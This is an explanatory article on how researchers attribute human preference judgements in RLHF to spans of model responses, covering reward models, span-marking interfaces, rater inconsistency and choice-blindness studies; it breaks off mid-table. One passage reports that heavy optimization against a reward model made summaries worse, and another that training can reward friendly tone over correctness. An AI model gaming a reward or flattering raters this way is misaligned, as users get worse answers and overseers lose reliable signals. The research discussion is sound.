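# Attributing human preferences to parts of a model's output: how raters mark or remove spans, and what the results show

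## What it means to attribute a preference to part of an output

Developers of language models pay people, called raters here, to read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. They then train the model on many thousands of these preference judgements. Each judgement covers a whole response. Attributing a preference to part of an output means finding out which words or sentences the preference came from. Researchers may ask raters to mark spans (continuous stretches of text, from one word to several sentences). They may also remove or rewrite spans, then have people, or a model that predicts people's judgements, judge the text again.

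The question matters in practice because training on a rater's choice strengthens whatever the rater favoured, which may be a correct fact or only a friendly tone. Newer training methods often use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

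### How a choice becomes a training signal

For example, in OpenAI's early work on summarization, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters a Reddit post and two summaries of it. Raters picked the better summary and gave their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers then added an output that produces a single number to a language model and trained the model to predict the raters' choices. The result is a reward model, which gives any response a score r.

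The Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects scores to choices:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing A rises to 73% if its score is 1 point higher than B's, and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B.

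Training on each pair raises the chosen text's score and lowers the rejected text's. The model can do this by changing how much weight it gives to any feature that differs between the two texts. Over many pairs, the effects of accidental differences tend to average out. But when features usually occur together, more pairs of the same kind do not help the model tell them apart.

The last step is optimization. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the summarizer so that its summaries scored higher. The summarizer writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, but the score arrives only when the summary is complete. From that score the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

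R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, π_SFT the starting model, π_RL the model in training, and β the weight of the penalty. Some constraint like this is necessary. Raters liked the summaries better after light optimization, but further optimization made the summaries worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

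Developers discard some of what raters tell them before anyone attributes a preference to part of an output. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters often answer on a graded scale of five or eight points, which developers then commonly reduce to a binary signal. He also points out that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

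### Three meanings of "which part did you prefer?"

In an invented example, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A reads, "Boil it for six minutes, then put it straight into cold water. Add salt so the water boils faster. Enjoy your breakfast!" Response B reads, "Boil it for six minutes. Large eggs need a little longer."

A rater who chooses A over B may have done so because of the cold water, the salt, or the good wishes at the end, or because A is longer. The reason could also lie in B, if the rater found its remark about large eggs unhelpfully vague. The recorded choice is consistent with all of these explanations. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) criticized overall preferences for this ambiguity in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where they proposed training on marked errors.

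The question "which part did you prefer?" can mean three things: which span the rater cites as the reason, which span changes the choice when removed, or which span someone ought to edit. Suppose the rater cites the cold water, and 70% of a large group of raters prefer the full response A to B. Suppose researchers then delete one span of A at a time and ask again. The figures below are invented, like the egg example.

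| Span of response A | Cited by the rater | Share choosing A without it | Drop from 70% | Needs editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Boil it for six minutes" | no | 20% | 50 points | no |
| "then put it straight into cold water" | yes | 68% | 2 points | no |
| "Add salt so the water boils faster." | no | 66% | 4 points | yes |
| "Enjoy your breakfast!" | no | 45% | 25 points | no |

Removing the span that raters cited barely changes their preference. Removing the good wishes changes which response the majority prefers, though no rater mentioned them. The sentence about salt needs correcting because a pinch of salt does not make water boil faster, but deleting it slightly reduces support for A because some raters believed it. An editor who relied on the removal results would leave the error in.

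Deleting the boiling time does the most damage, as it would in any answer to this question, but it cannot explain why A beat B, because B contains the same instruction. A removal test measures what a span contributes to its own response, which can differ from what it contributes to that response's advantage over another.

Real data show similar but less clear-cut gaps. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said which qualities they wanted in AI responses and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to match the qualities it did ask about. The reasons people gave for their choices tracked how they perceived the response more than its measurable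 features. Their written comments were more informative, since participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. Nobody removed anything from a response, so these associations don't show that length caused a choice. The length result also shows a limit of attributing preferences to spans, because length doesn't belong to any particular span.

Attention is also distinct from all three meanings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference judgements with records of how raters read. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the rater's estimated gaze was concentrated on an odd remark, in the response they chose, about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The rater may have found the remark amusing, or may have stumbled over it and chosen that response anyway.

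Of the three meanings, editing has the most direct check, which is to make the change and have someone else compare the two versions. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with minimal edits, and a separate group of raters preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. So people can often find a change that others will endorse, but this doesn't show that the flaw they fixed had decided any earlier choice.

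### v(S), the value of a partial response

To compare the effects of spans, researchers need a value for each shortened version of a response. If response A is divided into a set N of n spans, then for any subset S of N, v(S) is the value that raters give to the version that keeps only the spans in S. In the egg example, v(S) is the share of raters who prefer that version to B, so v(N) = 0.70. The leave-one-out effect of span i is v(N) − v(N without i), which is 0.25 for "Enjoy your breakfast!". When the effect of one span depends on which others are present, researchers may use Shapley values, which average a span's contribution over every order in which the spans could be added.

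The Bradley-Terry formula converts these shares into score differences. A 70% share corresponds to scoring 0.85 above B and a 45% share to scoring 0.20 below it, so the good wishes add about 1.05 units of reward. A span's effect can look larger or smaller depending on whether the researcher reports shares or score differences.

Estimating v(S) requires asking people, and a finite number of answers leaves sampling error. With 100 separate raters for each version, the standard error of a difference between two shares near 70% is about 6.5 percentage points. The 25-point effect of the good wishes would be easy to detect at that sample size, but the 2-point effect of the cold water would be too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error to one point would take more than 4,000 judgements per version.

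That calculation treats each rater's answer as fixed, but a rater's answer can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first rated only "slightly better" held up so poorly that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for removal tests, because two versions of a response that differ by one span will often be only slightly better or worse than each other.

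Ghafouri and colleagues found starker cases in PRISM, where some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person scored a greeting and its stock reply ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. If they are right, the same span counted for the response one time and against it the other. The researchers chose these cases because the scores diverged, so the cases show how much one person's scores can vary, not how much they usually do. Among all 683 pairs of closely similar items in PRISM that the same person had rated, about 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

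One defence of v(S) is to treat it as a probability. If a rater would choose A in 75% of contexts, then 0.75 fairly describes a weak preference, and the variation in the rater's choices is part of what v(S) measures. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many judgements, and they expect stable answers where one response is clearly better. But they object that the same figure can come from someone with no preference, or from someone responding to the order or wording of the question. Collecting more answers of the same kind reduces random error but solves neither problem.

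The value also depends on what raters are told to judge. Stiennon and colleagues told theirs to give the essence, clarity and accuracy of a summary more weight than its style. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Under instructions like Stiennon's, "Enjoy your breakfast!" would probably lose much of its 25 points. A report of v(S) therefore needs to include the question raters were asked, the comparison response and the group of raters.

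A reward model can supply v(S) more cheaply, but it introduces its own distortions. When a rater's edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the larger of OpenAI's two main reward models preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Since every deletion shortens the text, a model biased against shorter text will tend to overestimate the value of a deleted span.

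### The proposal to select the bad words directly

In September 2020, soon after OpenAI released its summarization work, a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, commented on it in the LessWrong thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). The comment observed that the reward model scores an entire sample, whereas tuning a language model requires a measure of how good each token is. In a longer post the same month, nostalgebraist questioned the need for whole-response scores and asked why raters could not simply select the tokens that were wrong. Researchers had already collected highlighted "rationales" for labels on film reviews in 2007.

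A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far. Suppose a model meant for nonfiction writes "Paris, the capital of Canada". The rater, nostalgebraist argued, wants "Canada" to be less probable at that point. That preference is already about one word in one context, so it corresponds directly to what the model computes. OpenAI's method has the rater reduce the preference to a verdict on the whole text, trains a reward model to infer the reasons for the verdict, and then uses reinforcement learning to identify which tokens were responsible. The most obvious alternative was to raise the likelihood of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad, though nostalgebraist allowed that related training objectives might behave better.

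Which word a rater should mark depends on the prompt. If the prompt had asked for the capital of Canada, the word to mark would be "Paris". The argument is strongest for errors of this kind, where a reader can locate the mistake and knows what is wrong. It is weaker for a missing warning, which has no token to select, or for an essay whose paragraphs are individually fine but badly ordered. nostalgebraist considered the view that people care about such large-scale structure and answered that models trained only to predict the next token already wrote strikingly good text. That is a fair point about how models can learn structure, but it leaves open whether a rater who dislikes the structure could say which word is at fault. The proposal also asks raters what to edit, and their answers may not reveal the reasons for their choices.

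One commenter doubted that the proposal would do away with learned rewards, since something must still convert raters' marks into a training signal. To this commenter, the result looked like OpenAI's own design with a horizon of 1, where the horizon is the number of steps over which training has to spread the credit for a reward. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would amount to reinforcement learning with a horizon of 1, with the marks as rewards and a penalty for drift, but said the horizon was not the only difference. OpenAI's reward arrives once, at the end, so its horizon has to span the whole text. If the horizon were cut to 1 and nothing else changed, the last token would get all the credit, and the trained model would match the starting model on every other token. The commenter agreed with nostalgebraist that a horizon of 1 makes sense only when individual tokens have their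 own rewards.

The exchange settled the point about horizons but only partly settled the one about learned rewards. Raising and lowering likelihoods works on texts that raters have marked. Reinforcement learning produces many texts that no rater has seen, and a reward model can score those too, so a developer who wants to train on fresh output needs some model of the marks. Stiennon and colleagues had themselves listed edits and explanations from raters as kinds of feedback worth exploring. In a chapter on practice as of 2026, Lambert still places token-level feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail, because the richer signal requires more complicated data collection.

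## Asking raters to mark spans: units, instructions and interface

The simplest way to learn which part of a response a rater preferred is to have the rater mark it. The researcher must first decide what raters can mark, whether a mark means liking or disliking, whether raters give a reason for each mark, how many marks to ask for, whether marking comes before or after the choice, and how to record something the response left out. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) criticises alignment researchers for treating such decisions as implementation details. All six interfaces that Shi compares end in a choice or a ranking, and none records which words the rater had in mind. Much of the evidence on marking therefore comes from related tasks, such as labelling film reviews and finding errors in translations.

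### Words or phrases: an experiment with film reviews

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, ran the first study of how instructions and interface affect what people mark. They recruited 332 people online and gave them all the same ten film reviews, totalling 2,254 words. The reviews varied in length, some were effusive or scathing, and two mostly recounted the film or the writer's memories of it. Participants labelled each review positive or negative and then, on the next screen, marked the words that supported their label. The analysis used 18 people for each version of the task.

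The first phase compared six wordings of the instructions. The plainest was to mark the most important words and phrases suggesting that the review was positive (or negative). Another added that participants should mark only words that would suggest the same thing in other reviews. Two set a target of 10% to 20% of the words, one of them with a running count on the screen. The last two came from earlier datasets. One was to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it, and the other was to mark all words suggesting the label.

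These wordings made little difference to how much people marked. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the wording, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even "the most important" and "all" produced similar amounts. The amount varied much more between individuals. Among people who read the wording about whether to see the film, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

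A later phase kept that wording and changed the interface. Until then, participants could drag the mouse across a phrase to mark all of it, and the typical participant marked about 12% of the words. When the researchers removed dragging, participants could still mark a phrase by clicking each word, but the typical share fell to about 5%. In this phase, the medians were 14.2% with dragging, 5.7% without it, and 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

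Much of the difference between the groups was in how much context people marked around the same word. One review contained the phrase "worst movie I have seen", and every participant in all three groups marked "worst". Nine of the 18 people who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with three who had to click and one who had to click and whose instructions said only "words". All of them were probably reacting to the same thing, so the share of text that a rater marks is a poor guide to how many reasons the rater had.

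Participants agreed almost perfectly on the labels but much less on the marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 1.0 for the labels on six reviews and at least 0.8 on the rest. For the marks it averaged about 0.3, rising to 0.38 when participants were asked to mark single words.

To see whether each version of the task pointed to the same words, Sullivan and colleagues counted how many participants marked each word and correlated the counts between versions:

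| Versions compared | 3 random participants each | 18 participants each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different wordings, same interface | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| With dragging and without | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Averaging over more people removes noise, so the correlations would rise somewhat from the first column to the second anyway. If the wording had no effect, a correlation of 0.60 between groups of three should rise to about 0.90 between groups of 18 (by the Spearman-Brown formula for averaged measurements), which is close to what happened. The same calculation for dragging predicts about 0.87, but the actual correlations were lower. So the interface changed which words people marked, and the wording had little effect. The first column also shows that when only three raters mark the text, the pattern depends heavily on who they are.

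The participants were marking evidence of a reviewer's opinion, which was usually obvious. Raters who compare AI responses report their own preferences and often disagree about them, so there is little reason to expect them to agree better on which spans to mark.

Raters agree most when they mark single words, and those marks are easy to count, but a word marked alone can lose its meaning. One reviewer joked that the film would be worth watching only if every other movie on earth had been destroyed. Most participants who did not drag to select a phrase marked only "destroyed", which on its own is not a criticism of a film. Free spans keep the context but leave each rater to decide where a span begins and ends, and the instructions for doing so vary. In *Error Span Annotation*, a scheme for judging translations, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) told raters that marking the rough area of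 an error was enough. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to imagine directing someone else's attention so that the other person could check the point as quickly as possible.

Their raters marked 1,448 spans containing about 115,000 words, an average of roughly 79 words per span. In the film study, the most common length was two words among people who could drag to mark text. A "free span" can be anything from a phrase to a paragraph, depending on the task. When a span is 79 words long, a researcher still has to find out which part of it the rater was reacting to.

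### Sentences and extracted claims

Raters who mark whole sentences cannot disagree about where a span starts, and a researcher can usually delete a sentence without leaving broken grammar behind. But one sentence may contain several things to like or dislike. In the egg example, "Boil it for six minutes, then put it straight into cold water" gives two instructions, and a mark on the sentence would not show which one mattered.

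Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, went below the sentence by splitting each response into claims that carry one piece of information each. Their interface of the same name prepares a pair of responses in several steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into short claims, using the original words as far as possible. A sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims.
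2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler text.
3. A measure of similarity in meaning links matching claims across the two responses, and GPT-4 supplies a keyword for each link.
4. The rater reads the two lists side by side with the original texts, can hover over a claim to see where it came from, and then chooses a response.

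The researchers first tried splitting responses into claims with simulated raters. A language model scored the helpfulness of either a whole response or its separate claims. The simulated rater then followed a Bradley-Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(s(A) − s(B))), where s is the score and a higher β means the rater follows it more reliably. On 50 pairs, every version that used claims beat the whole-text version when β was below 2, which the researchers took as evidence that splitting helps unreliable raters.

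One weakness of the simulation is that its formula for a response's score adds up the scores of the response's claims, although the accompanying text calls the result an average. Adding makes the gaps between responses larger. If A and B have ten claims each and A's claims score 0.1 higher on average, the gap is 1 instead of 0.1, and at β = 1 the simulated rater picks A 73% of the time instead of 52%. If the researchers did use sums, some of the benefit came from adding the scores instead of averaging them.

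The experiment with people is better evidence. Each of 160 participants made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the preferences recorded in a public Anthropic dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. When the researchers excluded answers given with full certainty, 138 participants remained and the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

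Shi and colleagues measure "accuracy" against a dataset of preferences, not facts. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, which draws on the same dataset, notes that only one person judged each pair. Its own raters matched those judgements 59% of the time. A gain of 4.7 points means participants agreed somewhat more often with an earlier rater. They may have read more carefully, or the fading of "irrelevant" claims may have steered them. The experiment used only ten pairs, so it is hard to know how far the gain would carry over to other responses.

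A further 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF, which were the full version, one without links and one without relevance shading. They rated the full version the most useful, at 4.31 on average, against 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading. Their accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and 63% respectively, which the researchers read as the same ordering. But with 108 judgements per version, the first two accuracy figures differ by one judgement and the last two by about three, so only the usefulness ratings provide much evidence about the two features.

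DxHF records only which response the rater chose, so it does not itself attribute preferences to spans. If raters also clicked on the claims that decided their choice, those claims would be a convenient unit. The researchers say DxHF suits factual comparisons but not judgements of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that raters could lose the overall impression of a text by reading it in pieces. A list of claims could also easily hide a span that makes no claim, such as "Enjoy your breakfast!", which had a surprisingly large effect in the egg example.

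### Liked, disliked, or both

Translation researchers usually mark only errors. That suits a task with a correct answer, but raters may prefer a response for its merits, which they can't record if they can mark only errors. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore let raters mark spans they liked as well as spans they disliked. Even with both options, the raters made 1,303 marks of dislike and only 145 of liking. The responses may have had more faults than merits, because they came from a fairly small model, or faults may be easier to point to.

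Sullivan and colleagues tested two-sided marking. After participants had marked words that supported their label, some also marked words that suggested the opposite label. They typically marked another 3.5% to 4.8% of the text, so marking only the chosen side leaves out some of what people noticed. Agreement on these opposing marks was lower still, at 0.19 to 0.26.

Participants often marked the same word as evidence both for and against a film. In two of the three groups that worked this way, 72.2% and 77.8% of people did so at least once. Many cases involved negation. For example, "not very interesting" counts against a film, but "interesting" alone suggests praise. In a review that praised a film for showing the consequences of abuse "instead of going for the usual happy ending", some participants marked "happy ending" for one side and the longer phrase for the other.

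Spans can also overlap because a rater has two opinions of the same words. CH-Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to mark a span as both liked and disliked if, for example, they liked its content but not its style. If the interface allowed only one colour per word, the rater would have to drop one of these opinions. Adding up likes and dislikes would lose both, because they would cancel out and the word would appear neutral.

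### Reason labels and the number of marks

A rater may both like and dislike the same span, and only a stated reason can explain why. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark 100 responses and explain each mark in their own words. They turned these explanations into a list of 20 reasons for liking a span, such as that it flags an important caveat, and 19 for disliking one, such as that it is too wordy or misrepresents its source. In the main study, raters ticked as many reasons as applied, 3.8 per span on average, and could add their own. Reasons are especially useful for long spans, where the rater could be reacting to many different things.

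Error categories take time to record. Raters in Kocmi and colleagues' scheme marked each translation error as minor or major but didn't assign it a category, such as terminology or grammar. They spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage, averaged across raters, compared with 49 seconds under the established scheme with categories. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) likewise attributes the saving mainly to dropping the categories. The two groups also differed in training, which could account for some of the gap. Kocmi and colleagues point out that someone can classify the errors later. That works for a mistranslated word, but someone else reading a marked paragraph may not be able to tell why the rater disliked it.

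Researchers also have to decide how many marks to request. Sullivan and colleagues set a minimum of one word per review, and their suggested range of 10% to 20% had no significant effect. CH-Wang and colleagues set no number, but they wonder whether future raters could mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about. That would come closer to asking raters what decided their choice.

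When marking is optional, some raters hardly do it. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six experienced raters a tool that highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in an article and its summaries. One rater never used it, while another selected 509 of the 1,836 words selected by the group. All six said the tool was useful, but the researchers suggest this may be because the raters worked for them. Nearly two thirds of the selected words were nouns, because raters were searching for shared content. The selections show what raters looked up, which may not be what they liked.

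Unmarked text is hard to interpret when raters choose how many spans to mark. Two groups of raters followed Kocmi and colleagues' instructions on the same translations, and one marked 0.45 errors per passage while the other marked 1.00. The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. Raters scored the undamaged version higher 86% of the time but marked the damaged part only 56% of the time. Raters sometimes lower a score because of something they don't mark, so leaving a span unmarked is only weak evidence that it had no effect on the score.

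This creates a problem for comparisons when both responses share text. Both egg answers say to boil the egg for six minutes. If a rater marks that instruction only in A, it will look like an advantage of A. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how often professional translators marked an error the same way when it appeared in two translations of one text. They did so for 27% of shared errors from Chinese to English and 45% from English to German when judging one translation at a time, and for 68% and 79% when they saw the two side by side. Showing both responses during marking is therefore an easy precaution, since a rater comparing responses needs to see both anyway.

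### Marking before or after the choice

Sullivan and colleagues' participants marked spans after labelling, so marking could not affect the label. But a rater who has already chosen may look for words that justify the choice. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters first marked spans in both responses, then ticked reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole, and then chose between them. Kocmi and colleagues also put marking before scoring, so that raters would have the errors in view when they gave the score.

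Asking raters to mark spans before they choose a response is sensible if the aim is a careful judgement. If the aim is to explain the judgement a rater would have made anyway, marking first may change that judgement. In the egg example, a rater who stops to assess each sentence might notice that the advice about salt is wrong and switch to B.

Song and colleagues provide some evidence that marking errors and choosing the better translation can lead to different results. The same three translators judged each pair both ways, and could call a tie when choosing. Scores calculated from the marked errors gave the same ranking as the direct choices for about 63% of pairs, counting ties. Possible reasons for the mismatch include ordinary inconsistency, the formula that turns errors into scores, and qualities that raters weigh without marking. A researcher who wants to know which response a rater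 prefers should still ask, because adding up the marks is not a reliable substitute.

Marking had little effect on translators' agreement about which Chinese-to-English translation was better (alpha was 0.25 with marks and 0.24 without). The difference was larger for English to German, at 0.36 with marks and 0.24 without. In Gooding and colleagues' pilot, which used a different measure, agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46 after the highlighting tool was introduced. But the raters were also new to that interface and had to rank several summaries instead of picking one, so highlighting may not have caused the drop. None of these studies varied only the order of marking and choosing. A researcher could test the effect of order by randomly assigning raters to mark first, choose first or never mark.

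### Recording an omission

When a response is missing a warning, raters who can mark only existing text may mark the sentence next to the gap, which makes that sentence look bad when nothing is wrong with it. They may also not record the omission at all.

Kocmi and colleagues printed the word "MISSING" after every translation so that raters could mark omissions. Raters marked it, with a severity, whenever something from the original was absent. The researchers didn't ask raters to mark the untranslated words in the original because they wanted a method that would also work when the original is audio or video. The number of missing items in a passage had a correlation of −0.45 with the rater's overall score, compared with −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones.

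Translation raters can check for omissions against the original text, but someone judging an answer to an open question has no such reference and must decide what the answer should have contained. A mark on "MISSING" would need a written note, because the mark doesn't show what is missing or where it belongs. Raters can report some of these omissions through CH-Wang and colleagues' questions about each response as a whole, where the listed reasons include that the text feels incomplete, lacks useful detail or ignores instructions.

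When raters compare two responses, one often contains what the other leaves out. If B never mentions cold water, the rater can mark the cold water in A as liked, which records B's omission without a special tag. DxHF makes such gaps easier to see, since a claim with no link has no close match in the other response. Marking the other response doesn't work when both leave out the same thing. A shared omission cannot explain why one response beat the other, but it may be the most important thing to fix, so an interface meant to guide editing still needs somewhere to record it.

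### Recording attention without asking

Researchers can record what raters read instead of asking them what mattered. *Tracing How Annotators Think* did this with a mouse, because eye tracking requires special equipment and a laboratory visit. The interface blurred all the text, and participants moved the pointer over it to reveal a little at a time. The software added up the time spent on each word. It ignored stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, when a person was probably just passing over the word, and stops longer than four seconds, when their attention may have wandered. Three hundred people judged ten pairs each, giving three readings for each of the 1,000 pairs.

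Participants often didn't finish reading the responses. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered towards the end. In 54% of trials they re-read something. They re-read the chosen response in 38.4% of trials and the rejected one in 25.4%, and when they re-read anything, they usually returned to the chosen response last.

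These times don't reliably show which words led to a preference. A long look may mean amusement or confusion, as with the remark about mayonnaise. The preference may also cause the reading, since someone who has almost decided on A may re-read it as a final check. And people who reach the same verdict don't necessarily dwell on the same words. For pairs of participants who agreed on the better response, the words that held both people's attention made up only 16% of the words that held either person's, compared with 13% for pairs who disagreed.

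The recordings are more useful for ruling explanations out. If a rater never uncovered a sentence, its content can hardly have influenced the rater's choice, though its length may have, by making the response look longer. A researcher who also collected marks could check whether raters cite text they had not read before choosing. Participants in this study gave only a general reason, such as "more helpful" or "more accurate", so their answers cannot be checked this way. The blur also makes reading slower and less natural. In a pilot, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly about the speed.

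### How long marking takes

Published estimates of the cost of marking differ enormously:

| Source | Basic task | Added step | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sullivan and colleagues | labelling a film review | marking support for the label | about 150% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | labelling a film review | marking support for both labels | about 280% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | comparing two long responses | marking spans and ticking reasons | 9% (455 against 419 seconds) |
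| Shi and colleagues | comparing two responses | reading linked claims | 18 seconds |

Marking one side took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone in the film study, but only 1.09 times as long as choosing alone in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. Most of this difference comes from how long the basic task takes. If marking added 45 seconds to each task, a 30-second label would take 2.5 times as long, but a 419-second comparison would take only 11% longer. The film reviews averaged 225 words and most had an obvious label. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters had to understand a deliberately difficult query, skim a source document and read two long responses before they could choose.

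A slow basic task cannot be the whole explanation, because these raters made about ten marks per pair and ticked nearly 40 reasons, and 36 seconds leaves less than a second per tick. Unless the two timings differ in some other way, part of the marking must have replaced work that raters would have done anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that people comparing long texts already work out what they like and dislike, so writing it down adds little. The order of the steps probably helped too, since their raters marked before choosing, whereas the film study's participants chose a label first and then went back through the review on a new screen.

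Having software mark the text first has saved only a little time so far. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, correcting automatic marks took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less for English-to-German ones.

The longer marking takes, the more useful the marks have to be. If raters have a fixed amount of time, marking at the film study's rate means collecting 60% fewer judgements, so the marks must be more useful than the extra labels raters could have produced instead. At CH-Wang and colleagues' rate, raters would make about 8% fewer judgements.

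## Whether raters can tell what moved them

A mark can explain a rater's choice only if the rater knows what caused the choice. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge for decades, mostly on choices unrelated to AI. They often change one detail of a situation, measure how much people's judgements change, and then ask them whether the detail influenced them.

### Explanations that miss the cause

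In the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had made a difference.

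A rater comparing two AI responses could likewise favour one because of its position on the screen. No span would then be the right one to mark, but the rater could easily find something to mark anyway.

A shopper who praised the weave may still have accurately reported an impression without knowing where it came from. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the experiment, also argues that sceptical conclusions from it rest on a mistaken view of what introspection is about.

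Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is much closer to span marking. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract. Others read a version that left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Removing a passage changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have.

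These are group averages, so a passage could have moved some readers up and others down. That probably doesn't vindicate the 86%, because the average should have risen if most of them were right. A better defence is that the drowning was so upsetting that nothing else could add much to the rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about what influenced them by judging what would plausibly have had an effect, so their answers are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women's reports of how these details affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was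 −0.31. Other people, who had read only brief descriptions of the details, guessed the effects about as well as the women did. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

Each of these correlations is based on only five details and on averages across people, so they are weak evidence about whether any one woman knew her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also noted that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

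### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test individual explanations. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

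Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included suspicions voiced only afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called this failure choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice such a trick if someone tried it on them.

Participants explained supposedly choosing the swapped photographs as confidently, and in as much detail, as they explained their real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped face had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, as when a participant praised a smile while looking at a solemn face. The researchers suggested that people may also invent many of their reasons for ordinary choices. But explanations that sound alike can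 have different origins, and without a swap there is no mismatch to show that a reason was invented.

### Swapped AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with one response, presented as their choice, and were asked to justify it in writing. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. The pages had no A or B label, and participants could not see the two responses side by side again.

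Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Language models sorted the justifications by which response they referred to, and the results were then checked by hand:

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
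| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too general to fit either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

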